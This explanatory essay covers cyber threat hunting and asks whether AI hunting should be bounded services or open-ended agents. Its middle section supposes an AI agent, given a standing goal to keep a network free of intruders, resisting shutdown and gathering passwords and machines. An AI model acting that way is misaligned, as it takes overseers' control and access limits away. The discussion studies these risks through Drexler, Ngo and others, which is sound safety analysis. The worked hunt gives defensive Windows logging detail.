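# Hypothesis-driven threat hunting: bounded task or open-ended pursuit?

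## What is threat hunting, and how does it differ from answering alerts?

Threat hunting is the search for intruders who are already inside a computer network but have not set off an alarm. Organisations hunt because automatic defences miss some break-ins, and an unnoticed intruder can spend weeks or months reading mail, copying files or preparing to encrypt every server. Hunters assume that somebody has got in, even without specific evidence, and search the network's records for traces.

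The name "threat hunting" comes from the military. In the mid-2000s, the US Air Force popularised the term "hunter-killer" for missions in which security experts searched data from their own networks for advanced threats, Richard Bejtlich writes in his 2017 foreword to *Hunt Evil*, by Akacki, Bianco and colleagues. He adds that senior analysts at General Electric, where he once directed incident response, later took junior ones on "hunting trips". *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (Maxam and Davis, 2024) reports that the US government now requires its federal civilian agencies to hunt for threats. Firms such as CrowdStrike and Cisco sell hunting as a service.

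### Telemetry, detection rules and alerts

Computers, networks and user accounts produce records of their activity, called telemetry. In *Building and Maturing Your Threat Hunting Program*, a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Szili (2019) divides telemetry into network data and endpoint data. Network data include web requests, connections that a firewall has let through, and look-ups in the domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into a numeric address. Endpoint data come from laptops and servers, and include logons and logoffs, new user accounts, and changes to group membership. Some of the most useful records, such as the full command line of each program that starts, exist only if an administrator has switched them on. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, therefore asks system owners in its guide *TTP-Based Hunting* (2021) to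 set up sensors for continuous collection before any hunt begins.

Two kinds of product hold most of this material. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs from across the organisation into one searchable store. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual machines and lets an analyst query many of them at once.

A detection rule is a pattern that software automatically checks against telemetry. When recorded activity matches the pattern, the software raises an alert for a human analyst to review. A simple rule might fire when somebody enters fifty wrong passwords for one account within a minute. Other alerts come from software that flags departures from usual activity. Somebody has to read both kinds of alert, which limits how many rules a defender can use. Akacki and colleagues would rather have five sharply tuned rules than thirty broad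 ones that overwhelm analysts with false alarms. Defenders therefore deliberately leave out rules that would match ordinary work too often, so they miss intruders whose activity looks like ordinary work.

Suppose a thief phones the IT help desk of a manufacturing company, poses as an accountant and persuades the clerk to reset the accountant's password. The thief logs in as the accountant through the company's remote-access service, uses administration tools that come with Windows to reach a server in the finance department, and sends out its contents a little at a time, hidden inside DNS look-ups. This may well trigger no detection rules, because the password is correct, the tools are Microsoft's own, and every machine makes DNS look-ups all day.

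The case is invented, but its parts are common. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, the part of Google that organisations call in after a break-in. Deceptive telephone calls were the second most common way in, at 11% of intrusions, behind exploited software flaws at 32%. Intruders who stayed longest tended to prefer genuine credentials to custom malware, and used built-in tools to blend in with normal administration, which security people call living off the land.

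Better rules alone do not close the gap, Bejtlich adds, because skilled intruders can obtain most of the products that defenders use and test their methods against them before attacking. Rules also cannot fire where little or no telemetry exists. Routers, remote-access gateways and the hypervisors that run virtual machines often cannot run EDR software, and Mandiant found intruders establishing themselves on these systems. Attackers were also typically using a flaw a week before the manufacturer released a repair, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days.

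### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. In Mandiant's cases, the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to espionage and North Korean IT workers, and cases in each group had a median dwell time of 122 days. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, malware that gives attackers hidden access to network appliances, went undiscovered for 393 days on average. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days. An organisation that did so would have lost its records of the original break-in about ten months before discovering an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

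In 52% of the 2025 investigations, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. An outside body, such as the police or another company, told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. Many of the cases in which attackers told the victim involved ransomware, because the criminals have to make contact to demand payment. Victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of ransomware cases.

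Mandiant can only count discovered intrusions, so its median dwell time excludes intruders nobody has found yet. Estimates from other samples are very different; Maxam and Davis, for example, cite an IBM average of 230 days. The 52% includes discoveries by both alerts and hunting, so it doesn't measure what hunters contribute. Dwell time is also an awkward measure of a hunting team's performance. Szili warns that hunters may need a long time to find a real threat, and a hunt that finds a two-year-old intrusion raises the organisation's average.

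The figures suggest that hunting is likely to be more useful against long intrusions than fast ones. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals or encrypts data. Mandiant measured the median delay before this hand-over at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. No hunt is that quick, so against such groups a defender depends on alerts and on acting on them at once. Mandiant recommends routine hunting for intrusions that last more than a year.

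### Hunting among the other security jobs

The thief in the finance server would look different to each of the people who defend a network.

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) triage alerts. When a rule fires, say because an accountant's login came from an unfamiliar country, an analyst checks whether she is travelling, then closes the alert or passes it on. Without an alert, the analyst has nothing to triage. Maxam and Davis compare the SOC to the guards at the gate of a military camp, and hunters to the patrols inside looking for anyone who has slipped past. An alert can also give a hunter a place to start, according to *Hunt Evil*, a guide from the software company Sqrrl, but the work counts as hunting only if the analyst investigates beyond what the tool found.

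Incident responders start work once somebody knows about the thief, however that person found out. They disable the stolen account, work out which files the thief took, look for other ways in that the thief may have prepared, and get the thief out.

Penetration testers and red teams attack the network themselves, with permission. Penetration testers usually look for weaknesses at its outer edge, while red teams try to get in and move around. A red team might well phone the same help desk and succeed with the same trick. The company would then learn that its clerk is too trusting, but not that a real thief had made the same call in March.

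Once the people who write detection rules know about the DNS trick, they can write a rule that fires on suspiciously long look-ups from finance machines, and the next thief who tries it will set off an alert. Hunting supplies much of their material. Bejtlich wanted each technique that worked on a hunt to become part of the SOC's repeatable routine, and Szili says hunting produces both evidence of an intruder, which goes to the incident responders, and ideas for new detection methods. A good hunter therefore keeps handing finished work over to automation and moving on to something else.

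The hunter in the example has received no alert or call. She wonders whether someone is smuggling data out through DNS, collects three months of look-ups from the finance department and notices that one machine has requested thousands of long, random-looking names. According to Szili, hunts turn up breaches of company policy and badly configured machines more often than malware or a human attacker.

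### The hunting hypothesis

Before she opened the logs, the hunter had a hunting hypothesis, a testable claim about what an undetected intruder may be doing in this network and what traces that would leave. The standard account is *Generating Hypotheses for Successful Threat Hunting* (Lee and Bianco, 2016), a SANS paper by two practitioners. They say a hypothesis starts from an observation, which may be as slight as an event that seems wrong. It must also be testable, meaning that the hunter has at least a chance of finding what she is looking for in the available data.

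Lee and Bianco sort hypotheses by where they come from, and accept that many draw on more than one source.

- Intelligence covers both reports about attackers and "friendly" intelligence, meaning knowledge of one's own organisation. *A bulletin warns that a gang is robbing manufacturers by way of DNS, so the hunter checks whether it is happening here.*
- Situational awareness is an up-to-date grasp of the network and of what matters in it. *The company moved its accounts to a new server last month, so the hunter asks who has been connecting to it.*
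- Domain expertise is what the hunter knows from experience. *Having administered Windows networks for years, she knows that accountants do not start remote-administration tools, and looks for accountants who did.*

Experience can also mislead. Infosec Institute's *Threat Hunting Methodologies* gives the example of a hunter who comes from government work and still sees the threats that governments face. It advises combining all the sources in one hypothesis. Bianco and Lee (2017) describe a way to do this in *Go To Hunt Then Sleep*. The hunter lists the organisation's most important processes and assets, adds the attackers likely to want them and those attackers' known methods, and then looks up related methods in ATT&CK.

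ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour. It sorts behaviour into tactics (an attacker's aims at a given stage) and techniques (the means of achieving them). For example, exfiltration, the removal of data from the network, is a tactic, and sending the data out over an unusual channel is one technique for it. Hunters use the catalogue as a shared vocabulary and as a checklist, because they can infer from each technique which records would show it. Intruders can change an address or a file name more easily than a technique, so a hunt for a technique stays useful for longer than a hunt for either of those. The catalogue covers only behaviour that somebody has already observed, so it won't include new techniques.

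Some hunts begin without a specific suspicion. Bianco's *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* describes a method he developed with colleagues at the software company Splunk, which distinguishes three types of hunt. In a hypothesis-driven hunt, the hunter supposes that a thief is using DNS and looks for evidence for or against. In a baseline hunt, she first establishes what is normal, such as how many look-ups each finance machine makes on a working day, and then examines the machines that deviate. In a model-assisted hunt, she trains a machine-learning model on examples of harmless or malicious look-ups and investigates the look-ups it flags. Bianco helped make the hypothesis central to threat hunting, but TechTarget's *Splunk details Sqrrl 'screw-ups' that hampered threat hunting* reports that he no longer thinks hypothesis-based hunts are enough on their own. But some of the writers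 whom Maxam and Davis review consider hunting without a hypothesis less efficient.

### Repairing a bad hypothesis

"Somebody is stealing our data" is a poor hypothesis because data can leave a company by email, web upload, memory stick or many other ways, and no team could finish a search that covered them all. In *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework*, Bianco treats this kind of concern as a topic and narrows it in two steps. He first names one method, so the hypothesis becomes that an attacker may be removing sensitive data by DNS tunnelling, which hides data in DNS look-ups. He then narrows the sensitive data to financial data.

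The hunter learns from the first step which log to open. The second step narrows down which machines to examine, even though a DNS log will not show whether the hidden data are invoices or engineering drawings. Bianco then fills in the ABLE checklist: the actor (here nobody in particular), the behaviour (DNS tunnelling), the location (the finance department's desktops and servers) and the evidence. Evidence covers both the source, DNS logs, and what the activity would look like there: unusually large or frequent queries, odd types of request, and the fingerprints of known tunnelling tools.

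Even the repaired hypothesis can be tested only if the company keeps the right records. Szili notes that many organisations log DNS queries but not the answers, so their hunters cannot look for unusually large answers. If a company kept no DNS logs at all, the hypothesis is untestable there. There is also some disagreement over what "testable" means. Bianco asks for a claim that the hunter can either prove or disprove, whereas in 2016 he and Lee required only a chance of finding something. A log full of strange look-ups can show that a tunnel exists, but the absence of such look-ups is weaker evidence that there is none, because a patient thief may send very little at a time.

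### The claim that hunting cannot be fully automated

Lee and Bianco recommend that hunters rely heavily on automation, but they insist that "the process itself cannot be fully automated" and that no product can do the hunting for an analyst. They argue this mainly because a hunt starts with a person's idea of what to look for and how to find it. Later SANS publications repeat the claim. Szili would let software fetch and reshape the data but leaves analysis and interpretation to people, and SANS Institute's *SANS 2018 Cyber Threat Hunting Survey* (2018) holds that hunting starts where automation ends. Bejtlich argues similarly that attackers can rehearse against a product but not against an inventive person.

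The claim that hunting cannot be fully automated is partly true by definition. If hunting means looking for whatever automated systems have missed, any part that is automated stops counting as hunting, so the claim can never be proved false. The Sqrrl guide goes further and includes "human-driven" in its definition. Bianco's later definition for PEAK is more permissive and covers "any manual or machine-assisted process" that aims to find incidents which automated detection missed. The rest of the claim is factual: no machine can think of a good hypothesis for a particular network or interpret the results. The authors argue this from experience in the trade, and they wrote between 2016 and 2019, before language models were commonly used to write queries and read logs.

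The claim also leaves open how much of a hunt would be hard to automate. Collecting the finance department's DNS logs and counting the long names is a limited task that a tool can finish. But suppose the tool finds the machine with thousands of strange look-ups. Somebody has to ask which account was in use on it, where else that account has logged on, and whether those other machines show anything odd. If defenders can also divide these follow-up questions into limited tasks, a set of tools that each finish one task and stop could do a hunter's work. Otherwise, a hunt needs a person or a machine that keeps trying to find the intruder from one query to the next, for as long as that takes.

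## What would make hunting a bounded task, and what would make it open-ended?

People who study advanced AI disagree about a similar choice, between many limited tools and one persistent agent. Drexler (2019) argues for the tools in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposes a large collection of AI services, whereas many earlier writers had pictured highly capable AI as a single agent that would choose its own successive actions towards a goal, improve itself and act on the world. One service might translate text, another design a spacecraft and a third criticise the design, while others would build new services on request. Together they could do everything a general agent could, so he calls the idea comprehensive AI services.

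### Services in place of one agent

The services in Drexler's proposal deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His favourite example is machine translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the sentence. Knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives would improve the translation but would not give the system any aim beyond that sentence. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a short reference entry, contrasts such a service with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

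The contrast matters for safety because of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014, that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that even the goal of playing the best possible chess could lead a system to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepts Bostrom's argument, but only for goals without a fixed scope or end. A translation system that stopped to acquire more computers would deliver its sentence late, and its developers would select a version that did not.

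On this argument, an AI agent with a standing goal of keeping a network free of intruders would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because somebody might break in afterwards. Having more passwords and machines would also help it pursue that goal. A tool that searches last month's DNS look-ups for hidden data has no such reason to resist being switched off. The argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any existing security product behaves this way.

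Drexler argues against a single, opaque system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world, not against all agents. He counts "stable, task-focused agents" among the services he proposes, and notes that even a system that takes no actions can meet the formal conditions for a rational agent. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A hunting tool that chose its own queries could therefore still be one of his services. Hunting would be a counterexample to his proposal only if it required a system with lasting goals.

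He expects AI to do much of the work of defence. He thinks competition will push people to let AI act directly where speed is critical, as in launching defensive missiles. He expects people to keep control of strategy, because they have time to choose among the good options AI can offer. A strategy chosen slowly can still include very fast responses, as American nuclear strategy does. He also outlines a world that could live safely alongside hostile superintelligent agents. Its defenders would first run contests between simulated attackers and defences, then deploy well-resourced security services before any threat appeared, and maintain surveillance and protective measures from then on.

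This sketch is mostly about physical security. On hacking, Drexler notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security. Such a proof covers only how the software behaves, so it would not stop the thief who phoned the help desk. Surveillance that never ends is also hard to fit into a theory of bounded tasks. Drexler could answer that it consists of many short jobs, since he describes the worldwide pursuit of better technology as a mass of loosely connected tasks that each end. For hunting, that answer works only if one job can continue the investigation from where the last one stopped.

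### Ngo's objection

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) takes the proposal seriously but doubts many of its conclusions. His main objection is that it is harder to ensure the safety of more powerful services, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Combining services for unfamiliar tasks would take a broad understanding of the world. A coordinator with that understanding could be dangerous if it had goals of its own, because it could use the other services to reach them.

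Suppose a company builds a separate tool for each step in tracing the DNS thief, from finding the long names to listing the account's other logons. Each tool is simple to check. But someone still has to notice that the account matters more than the machine, and that an odd logon in another department may belong to the same intrusion. If a program makes those judgements, most of the difficulty and risk of hunting lies in that program.

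One reply, from Drexler's report, is that coordination is also a service. Choosing systems, supplying them with resources and checking their work are all tasks with a limited scope and an end. He would add that translation already combines broad knowledge with a narrow task. But translation is a poor model for a hunt, because a translator receives all its input at the start, while a hunter has to keep deciding what to look at next.

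Drexler's discussion of cancer research is closer to a hunt, because each result would change what happened next. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had worried that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody needs to give one system the whole task. Separate systems, none with the goal of curing cancer, could develop laboratory techniques, run experiments, model cells and compare proposals for the next project, while people oversaw spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment.

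Drexler shows how people might divide such work, but not that the divided system would perform as well as a unified agent. His remaining disagreement with Ngo is about performance, which can be tested in hunting. Ngo also expects competition to favour unified agents eventually, which matters more when the opponent adapts.

### Six things that "open-ended" can mean

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agency on four scales, each from zero to five. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal to generating its own goals and interpreting vague ones. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do.

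Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, a three for autonomy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets the same grade when it can use tools such as a web browser. But AlphaGo gets only a one for efficacy and a one for generality, because it can affect nothing except a game of Go, while Claude gets a three for each. A system can therefore make many decisions for itself within very narrow limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the grades can change when developers give the same model new tools or a memory. An AI model that can read a company's logs becomes a different kind of agent if it also gets an administrator's password.

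None of the four scales records when a system has to stop, so an agent that hunts for an hour and one that hunts indefinitely could get the same grades. Deciding whether hunting is bounded or open-ended requires separating six properties that people tend to group under the word "open-ended".

- Who sets the goal? *An analyst may ask for a search for DNS tunnelling, or the software may decide what is worth looking for.*
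- Are the steps fixed beforehand? *A script runs the same three queries every time, while a hunter chooses the second after seeing the result of the first.*
- Are the scope and permissions fixed? *The hunter may have access to the finance department's logs and nothing else.*
- Is there a budget and a stopping rule? *The search may end after 200 queries, or at five o'clock.*
- Does memory last between runs? *Software may start afresh each night, or carry forward a suspicion about one account.*
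- Does the system only read, or does it also act? *It may report a suspicious account, or disable it.*

These properties can vary independently. A script that locks an account after fifty wrong passwords acts on the network, even though its author specified every step. An agent with read-only access could keep reading indefinitely.

A hunting tool that only reads data and writes reports can still do harm, because people act on the reports. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give an efficacy score of zero to a system that can only observe, but they give a two to ChatGPT-3.5, which produced only text, because its answers influenced the people who read them. If a hunting tool's report wrongly identifies an accountant as a suspect, an analyst may disable her account on the last day of the tax year.

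### Four cases

The table applies the six properties to a saved query run nightly, a chess engine with a time limit, a human hunter with one week, and an AI agent instructed to keep the network free of intruders.

| | Nightly query | Chess engine | Human hunter | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The analyst who saved the query | Its programmers | Her manager, though she may choose the hypothesis | The network's owner, but the agent has to interpret it |
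| Fixed steps? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed scope and permissions? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she obtains more access | Not in the instruction |
| Budget and stopping rule? | Yes, for each run | Yes, for each move | Yes | No |
| Memory between runs? | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Yes, to follow a long trail |
| Reads or acts? | Reads | Returns a move | Reads and reports | Both |

A company might keep the nightly query for ten years, but each run still searches one day's records for one pattern, returns the matches and stops. The query keeps running because it is on a schedule, which an administrator can cancel. It also never follows up on a match, so a strange look-up on Monday doesn't make it search that machine more closely on Tuesday.

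A chess engine chooses unscripted moves by examining possible continuations, often from positions that have never occurred before. The rules of chess limit what it can do, and the clock ends its search. Minsky's worry was about a system trying to play the best possible chess without any limit. Acquiring more computers would not help an engine with five seconds for its move unless it could get and use them within that time. A time limit therefore protects people only in combination with limits on access, since a hunting program with an administrator's password could do a great deal of damage in one hour.

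A human hunter remembers earlier hunts and has ambitions far beyond the current one, but her task is still bounded because her employer sets the deadline and decides what she may access. If she is still following a trail when the deadline arrives, she can ask for another week, and her manager decides whether the search continues. Software could do the same by reporting the unfinished trail and letting someone else decide whether to continue.

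But if a second program automatically granted more time until the first one found an intruder, the two together would be open-ended, whatever limit applied to each run. Drexler denies that a collection of services must behave like one agent, but he accepts that agent-like behaviour could emerge from their interactions and considers this a real concern.

The AI agent's instruction to keep the network free of intruders sets a goal but specifies very little else. No search can complete the job, because the network has to stay free of intruders afterward. It is also unclear who counts as an intruder. A penetration tester with a contract presumably doesn't, but a former employee whose account still works might. The word "keep" suggests that the agent should remove intruders as well as find them.

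The company could give the same AI model a much smaller job, such as searching the finance department's September DNS logs for tunnelling, using at most 200 queries, and reporting the result. The model's abilities would be the same in both jobs, so whether a hunt is bounded depends largely on the assignment and its permissions.

### Adaptive hunting within limits

Of the four, only the nightly query has fixed steps, and only the AI agent has no end point. A system that chooses its steps along the way is adaptive, but that alone doesn't make its work open-ended. A hunt is bounded if someone has decided in advance which records the hunter may consult, what permissions it has and how much it may spend, and if the hunt returns a result and stops. In an open-ended hunt, the scope and end point are left open as well as the steps.

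A program with a small query budget can still adapt to what it finds. Suppose it may run ten queries, and each comes back either clean or suspicious. There are 1,024 possible sequences of results, and the program could respond differently to each one without exceeding ten queries.

In such a hunt, a program might be allowed 40 queries of three months of DNS and logon records from the finance department. It finds the machine with the strange look-ups, traces the account in use there to two other finance machines and searches them. One of them has been connecting to a server in the engineering department, which the program may not search. It stops after 23 queries and reports the tunnel, the three machines and the connection it could not follow.

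Hunters call each of those turns a pivot, a new query chosen because of what the last one returned. The limits kept the program out of the engineers' files, but they also stopped it from following the evidence further. Somebody now has to read the report and approve a second hunt, and the thief can keep copying files in the meantime. Wider permissions would shorten the delay and also give the program access to more.

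Training can be much more open-ended than the hunts a system later performs. Drexler describes AI agents that learn by seeking out new experiences, and argues that developers can use the resulting skills for bounded tasks. He also points out that developers can keep a digital system's memory separate from its work. A hunting product could learn from a thousand finished hunts in its maker's laboratory, and each copy could still start every new hunt with no memory of the previous one.

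That separation has a drawback in hunting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that language models without lasting memory struggle to pursue long-term goals, which makes them safer but also less useful against a patient intruder. Intrusions like those using BRICKSTORM can go unnoticed for over a year, so a hunter may have to connect events many months apart. A case file could carry facts about those events from one run to the next, and people could read, correct or delete it. But if the file also contained an instruction to watch the accountant's machine until something happened, it would pass on a lasting goal as well.

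### What evidence would count

The most direct test would compare the two designs on the same network, where a red team has planted several intrusions. In the first design, one AI agent hunts continuously and keeps its own notes. In the second, the same model works in short runs with fixed permissions, and each run leaves a case file for the next. A coordinator hands out one assignment at a time and then stops. Both designs get the same records and the same total number of queries. The testers compare recall (the share of malicious events that each design found), precision (the share of flagged events that were malicious) and how long each design took.

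If the short runs did about as well as the continuous agent, that would be good evidence that bounded tools can hunt. The case for open-ended pursuit would be stronger if the continuous agent kept finding intrusions that the short runs lost, either at the handover between runs or when a trail led outside the permitted records. The testers would first have to try several kinds of case file, because a badly designed one could explain the losses.

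The limits also have to be tight. A program that could read every record and run ten million queries would meet the definition of a bounded service, but we would learn little from its success about whether limited tools are enough. A useful result would show how performance changes as the limits tighten.

Human practice offers weaker evidence. If professional hunters regularly find intruders within fixed deadlines and pass on what they know in writing, the work can probably be divided into smaller tasks. But hunters also remember old cases and talk informally with colleagues, so their written notes may matter less than they seem to.

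Some results would be easy to misread. An agent that beats a set of saved queries shows that adapting helps, which Drexler could accept. An agent that does better with a day than with ten minutes may only show that ten minutes was too short. Even a year-long investigation would not prove that hunting needs a lasting agent, unless there was a reason a series of shorter hunts could not have connected the same clues. Success against planted intruders who never change their behaviour would be weak evidence that bounded hunts work against an opponent who learns their limits. An intruder who discovered that hunters search the finance department only in the first week of each month could stay quiet for that week.

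## How does one hunt proceed from hypothesis to finding?

The more steps of a hunt someone can write down before it starts, the more tightly a defender can limit it. The following hunt is invented, including the firm, its staff and its numbers, but the Windows records are real.

A firm with 2,000 Windows machines receives a bulletin about a gang that steals administrators' passwords and then moves between servers by remotely creating scheduled tasks on them. A scheduled task tells Windows to run a program at a certain time or after a certain event. Administrators use these tasks for backups and updates, and can also create them remotely. The firm suspects that the gang is already in its network and gives a hunter one week to find out.

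### The TaHiTI method

Threat hunting still has no formally accepted methodology, despite several published frameworks, according to a 2025 industry report cited in *Towards a Cognitive-Support Tool for Threat Hunters* (2026). One of the more detailed frameworks, TaHiTI (Targeted Hunting integrating Threat Intelligence), comes from seven security specialists at Dutch banks, where each hunting team had been developing its own approach. *TaHiTI Threat Hunting Methodology* (Van Os, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) divides a hunt into three phases.

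- Initiate: something triggers the idea for a hunt, and the team writes a short summary with a first hypothesis and a priority. *The summary joins a backlog, from which the team picks its next hunt.*
- Hunt: the team settles the details, then retrieves and analyses the data. *If the data turn out to be incomplete or the question too narrow, the team changes the plan and tries again.*
- Finalise: the team writes up what it found and passes the results to whoever can use them. *A stolen account goes to the incident responders, and a missing log to the people who run the server.*

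Most of the work happens in the middle phase, where hunters alternate between "define/refine" and "execute". In each round, they may change the hypothesis, the scope, the data sources or the method of analysis. Van Os and colleagues suggest setting a time limit and deciding at regular intervals whether to continue. According to ONE Conference's workshop notice *TaHiTI, threat hunting methodology*, real teams depart from the scheme in many ways, and its developers have since revised it.

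There is little evidence on how well the method works. Mokoena (2025), in *A methodological approach to investigating lateral movement attacks*, applied it to five simulated attacks in a virtual laboratory and judged it suitable for detecting intruders who move between machines. The test shows that a hunter can follow the steps. But because the same project staged the attacks and hunted for them, the test is much weaker evidence that the steps would lead to an intruder nobody knew about.

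### From suspicion to query

In TaHiTI's terms, the bulletin is the trigger. The hunter narrows the suspicion to the hypothesis that, within the last 30 days, an intruder has used a stolen administrator account to run programs on the firm's servers by creating scheduled tasks from another machine. She cannot look further back because the firm's central log store keeps logon records for only 30 days.

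The behaviour is well known. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, describes how intruders use Windows Task Scheduler to run programs remotely as they move through a network. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that they typically need an administrator's account or something similar on the target machine, which is why the hypothesis mentions one. The hypothesis is also testable. Van Os and colleagues contrast this with claims such as "attackers are removing evidence of their presence on systems". A hunter could look for cleared logs, but finding none would not disprove the claim.

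If the hypothesis is right, the target server should hold three records.

- A network logon. Windows records a successful logon as event 4624, on the machine that somebody has reached, and marks logons over the network as type 3.
- The creation of a task. According to Microsoft's *4698(S): A scheduled task was created*, this event includes the account, the task's name and its full content, including the program it will run.
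- The start of that program, which Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created. (Windows 10)* describes.

The first two records share a logon ID, a number that Windows assigns to each session. The hunter can use this number to match a task to its logon.

But these records may not exist. Microsoft's *Audit Other Object Access Events* lists the setting that controls task records as "not configured" by default. Microsoft recommends switching it on for servers and says it produces few events. The hunter counts the machines that have sent at least one task record and finds 1,940. The other 60 include 12 servers. She writes down their names and continues, because 97% of the machines is enough to start with. If none of the machines had kept these records, the hunt would have ended here. A shorter edition of *TaHiTI* from Betaalvereniging, the Dutch payments association, counts a hunt as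 failed when the data it needs do not exist.

The hunter could now copy *Remote Scheduled Task Creation via RPC*, a detection rule from the software company Elastic that identifies remotely created tasks by two fields in the task record. She first asks a colleague to create a harmless task on two test servers, one new and one old, following MITRE's advice to test queries with people who imitate attackers. The query finds the task on the new server but misses it on the old one, because older versions of Windows produce the record without those two fields.

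She therefore changes the query to identify a remote task by its associated logon. This revision is part of TaHiTI's loop, even though the hunt has not yet produced any results.

```
For every task-creation event (4698) in the last 30 days:
    look on the same machine for a logon event (4624)
        whose new session has the same logon ID
        and whose logon type is 3 (network)
    if there is one:
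        show the time, machine, account, task name, program,
        source address and source computer name
```

The query shows both the address and the name of the source computer because one of them is often missing. Microsoft's *4624(S): An account was successfully logged on* explains that this depends on how the two machines checked the password. The record probably lacks the computer's name under Kerberos, the usual system in company networks, and it lacks the address under the older NTLM system.

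Even a correct query cannot find activity on the 60 silent machines or anything older than 30 days. It also misses an intruder who alters an existing task instead of creating a new one, because Windows records changes to a task as a separate event.

### From 48,000 tasks to three

The query returns 48,000 tasks, or 1,600 a day, which is why the firm never used Elastic's version as a detection rule. Elastic warns of a "high possibility of benign activity". The rule runs every five minutes and raises at most 100 alerts each time, so a burst of harmless tasks could also use up the limit and leave a malicious task without an alert.

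Nearly all of the 48,000 tasks come from the management software that installs updates and checks settings. It creates about 25 tasks a month on each machine. The hunter excludes a task only if the software's account created it, from the software's server, to run one of six usual commands. This removes 47,600 tasks and leaves 400.

A looser filter would have been easier to write, but it could have hidden an intruder's task. Elastic's *A scheduled task was created* suggests excluding accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which usually belong to computers, and tasks associated with common software updates. But intruders can name a task whatever they like. In a case Microsoft analysed, the state-sponsored group HAFNIUM called its task "WinUpdate".

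Even the strict filter would hide an intruder who had taken over the management server, which can run programs on every machine in the firm. The hunter checks that only the usual six commands appear under the software's account, but an intruder could replace an update package and use one of those six to install it.

Of the remaining 400 tasks, 380 belong to the backup software, which creates one task on each of 19 servers every working night. Each server has exactly one such task for each of the 20 working nights in the period, so the hunter can rule out an extra task among the 380, but not a change to what a backup does. A backup account can read almost every file on a server and normally copies large amounts of data at night, so a thief who used it would look much like the backup software.

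No program accounts for the last 20, so the hunter asks the head administrator. MITRE recommends working with the people who run the systems to learn what harmless activity looks like. She calls him because an intruder with an administrator's password might be reading his email. Before reading out the list, she asks what work he remembers from the past month, since a busy person may "recognise" any task that sounds plausible. He accounts for 17 of the 20 as software installations and restarts, and finds written change records for 15 of those.

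The other two depend on his memory. He might mistake an intruder's tasks for his own if the intruder had used his account, and he would have good reason to explain the tasks away if he were the intruder. The hunter marks the two as unconfirmed and turns to the three tasks he cannot explain.

### Following the account

Each of the three tasks comes with a machine, an account, a source computer, a program and a time, and the hunter could pivot on any of these. If every answer gave five more leads, there would be 125 routes of three pivots each from a single task. She has three days left, so she has to choose which routes to follow.

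She first looks for something the three tasks have in common. Van Os and colleagues call this "grouping" and suggest looking for shared accounts and connections. One administrator account created all three tasks. It belongs to Tom, who looks after the printers and some of the databases.

Van Os and colleagues use "pivoting" slightly more narrowly. In their usage, a hunter who has found one technique consults threat intelligence to learn which attackers use it and what else they tend to do, then extends the hunt accordingly. Both meanings apply here, since the hunter can follow Tom's account to other machines and use the bulletin and ATT&CK to identify other behaviour to look for.

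The hunter lists all 611 network logons by Tom's account in the 30 days. Of these, 608 came from the server where all the administrators work, and three came from a desktop computer in the warehouse.

The unexplained task on a print server turns out to be innocent. It belongs to one of the 608 ordinary logons. Tom's account created it at 2:10 on a Tuesday afternoon, and it runs a short script that deletes stuck print jobs. When the hunter phones Tom and asks what he did on the server that day, he describes the script before she mentions it and says he forgot to write a change record. The help desk also has a complaint from that morning about a jammed printer.

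Tom's explanation covers only one session, so it does not clear the account. A thief with his password would use the same account on the same days as he does. Clearing the account now would risk the anchoring bias that Van Os and colleagues warn of, in which hunters hold on to early information and ignore what comes later. The hunter therefore asks about the other two tasks separately. Somebody created them from the warehouse desktop on a Saturday, one on a file server at 23:40 and the other on the payroll server twelve minutes later. Tom says he was at home and has never used that computer.

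She calls the incident responders at once, because van Os and colleagues want them told about any suspected breach, not only confirmed ones. The responders decide when to disable Tom's account and which machines to disconnect. The hunter does not join their team, but she may keep looking for other affected machines while they work.

The records of started programs show that both tasks packed a folder into a compressed file, using an ordinary program that the firm's own staff use. On the payroll server, the folder contained salary records.

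The third logon from the warehouse desktop reached an old server that prints parcel labels, at 23:31 on the same Saturday. The query found no task there, but the hunter recognizes the server as one of the 12 she listed on Monday that send no task records, so the query could not have found one. Windows also keeps each task in a file on the machine itself, as Microsoft explains in its HAFNIUM analysis, so she asks a responder to look there. He finds a task with the same command, which shows that the intruder had used the label server nine minutes before the file server.

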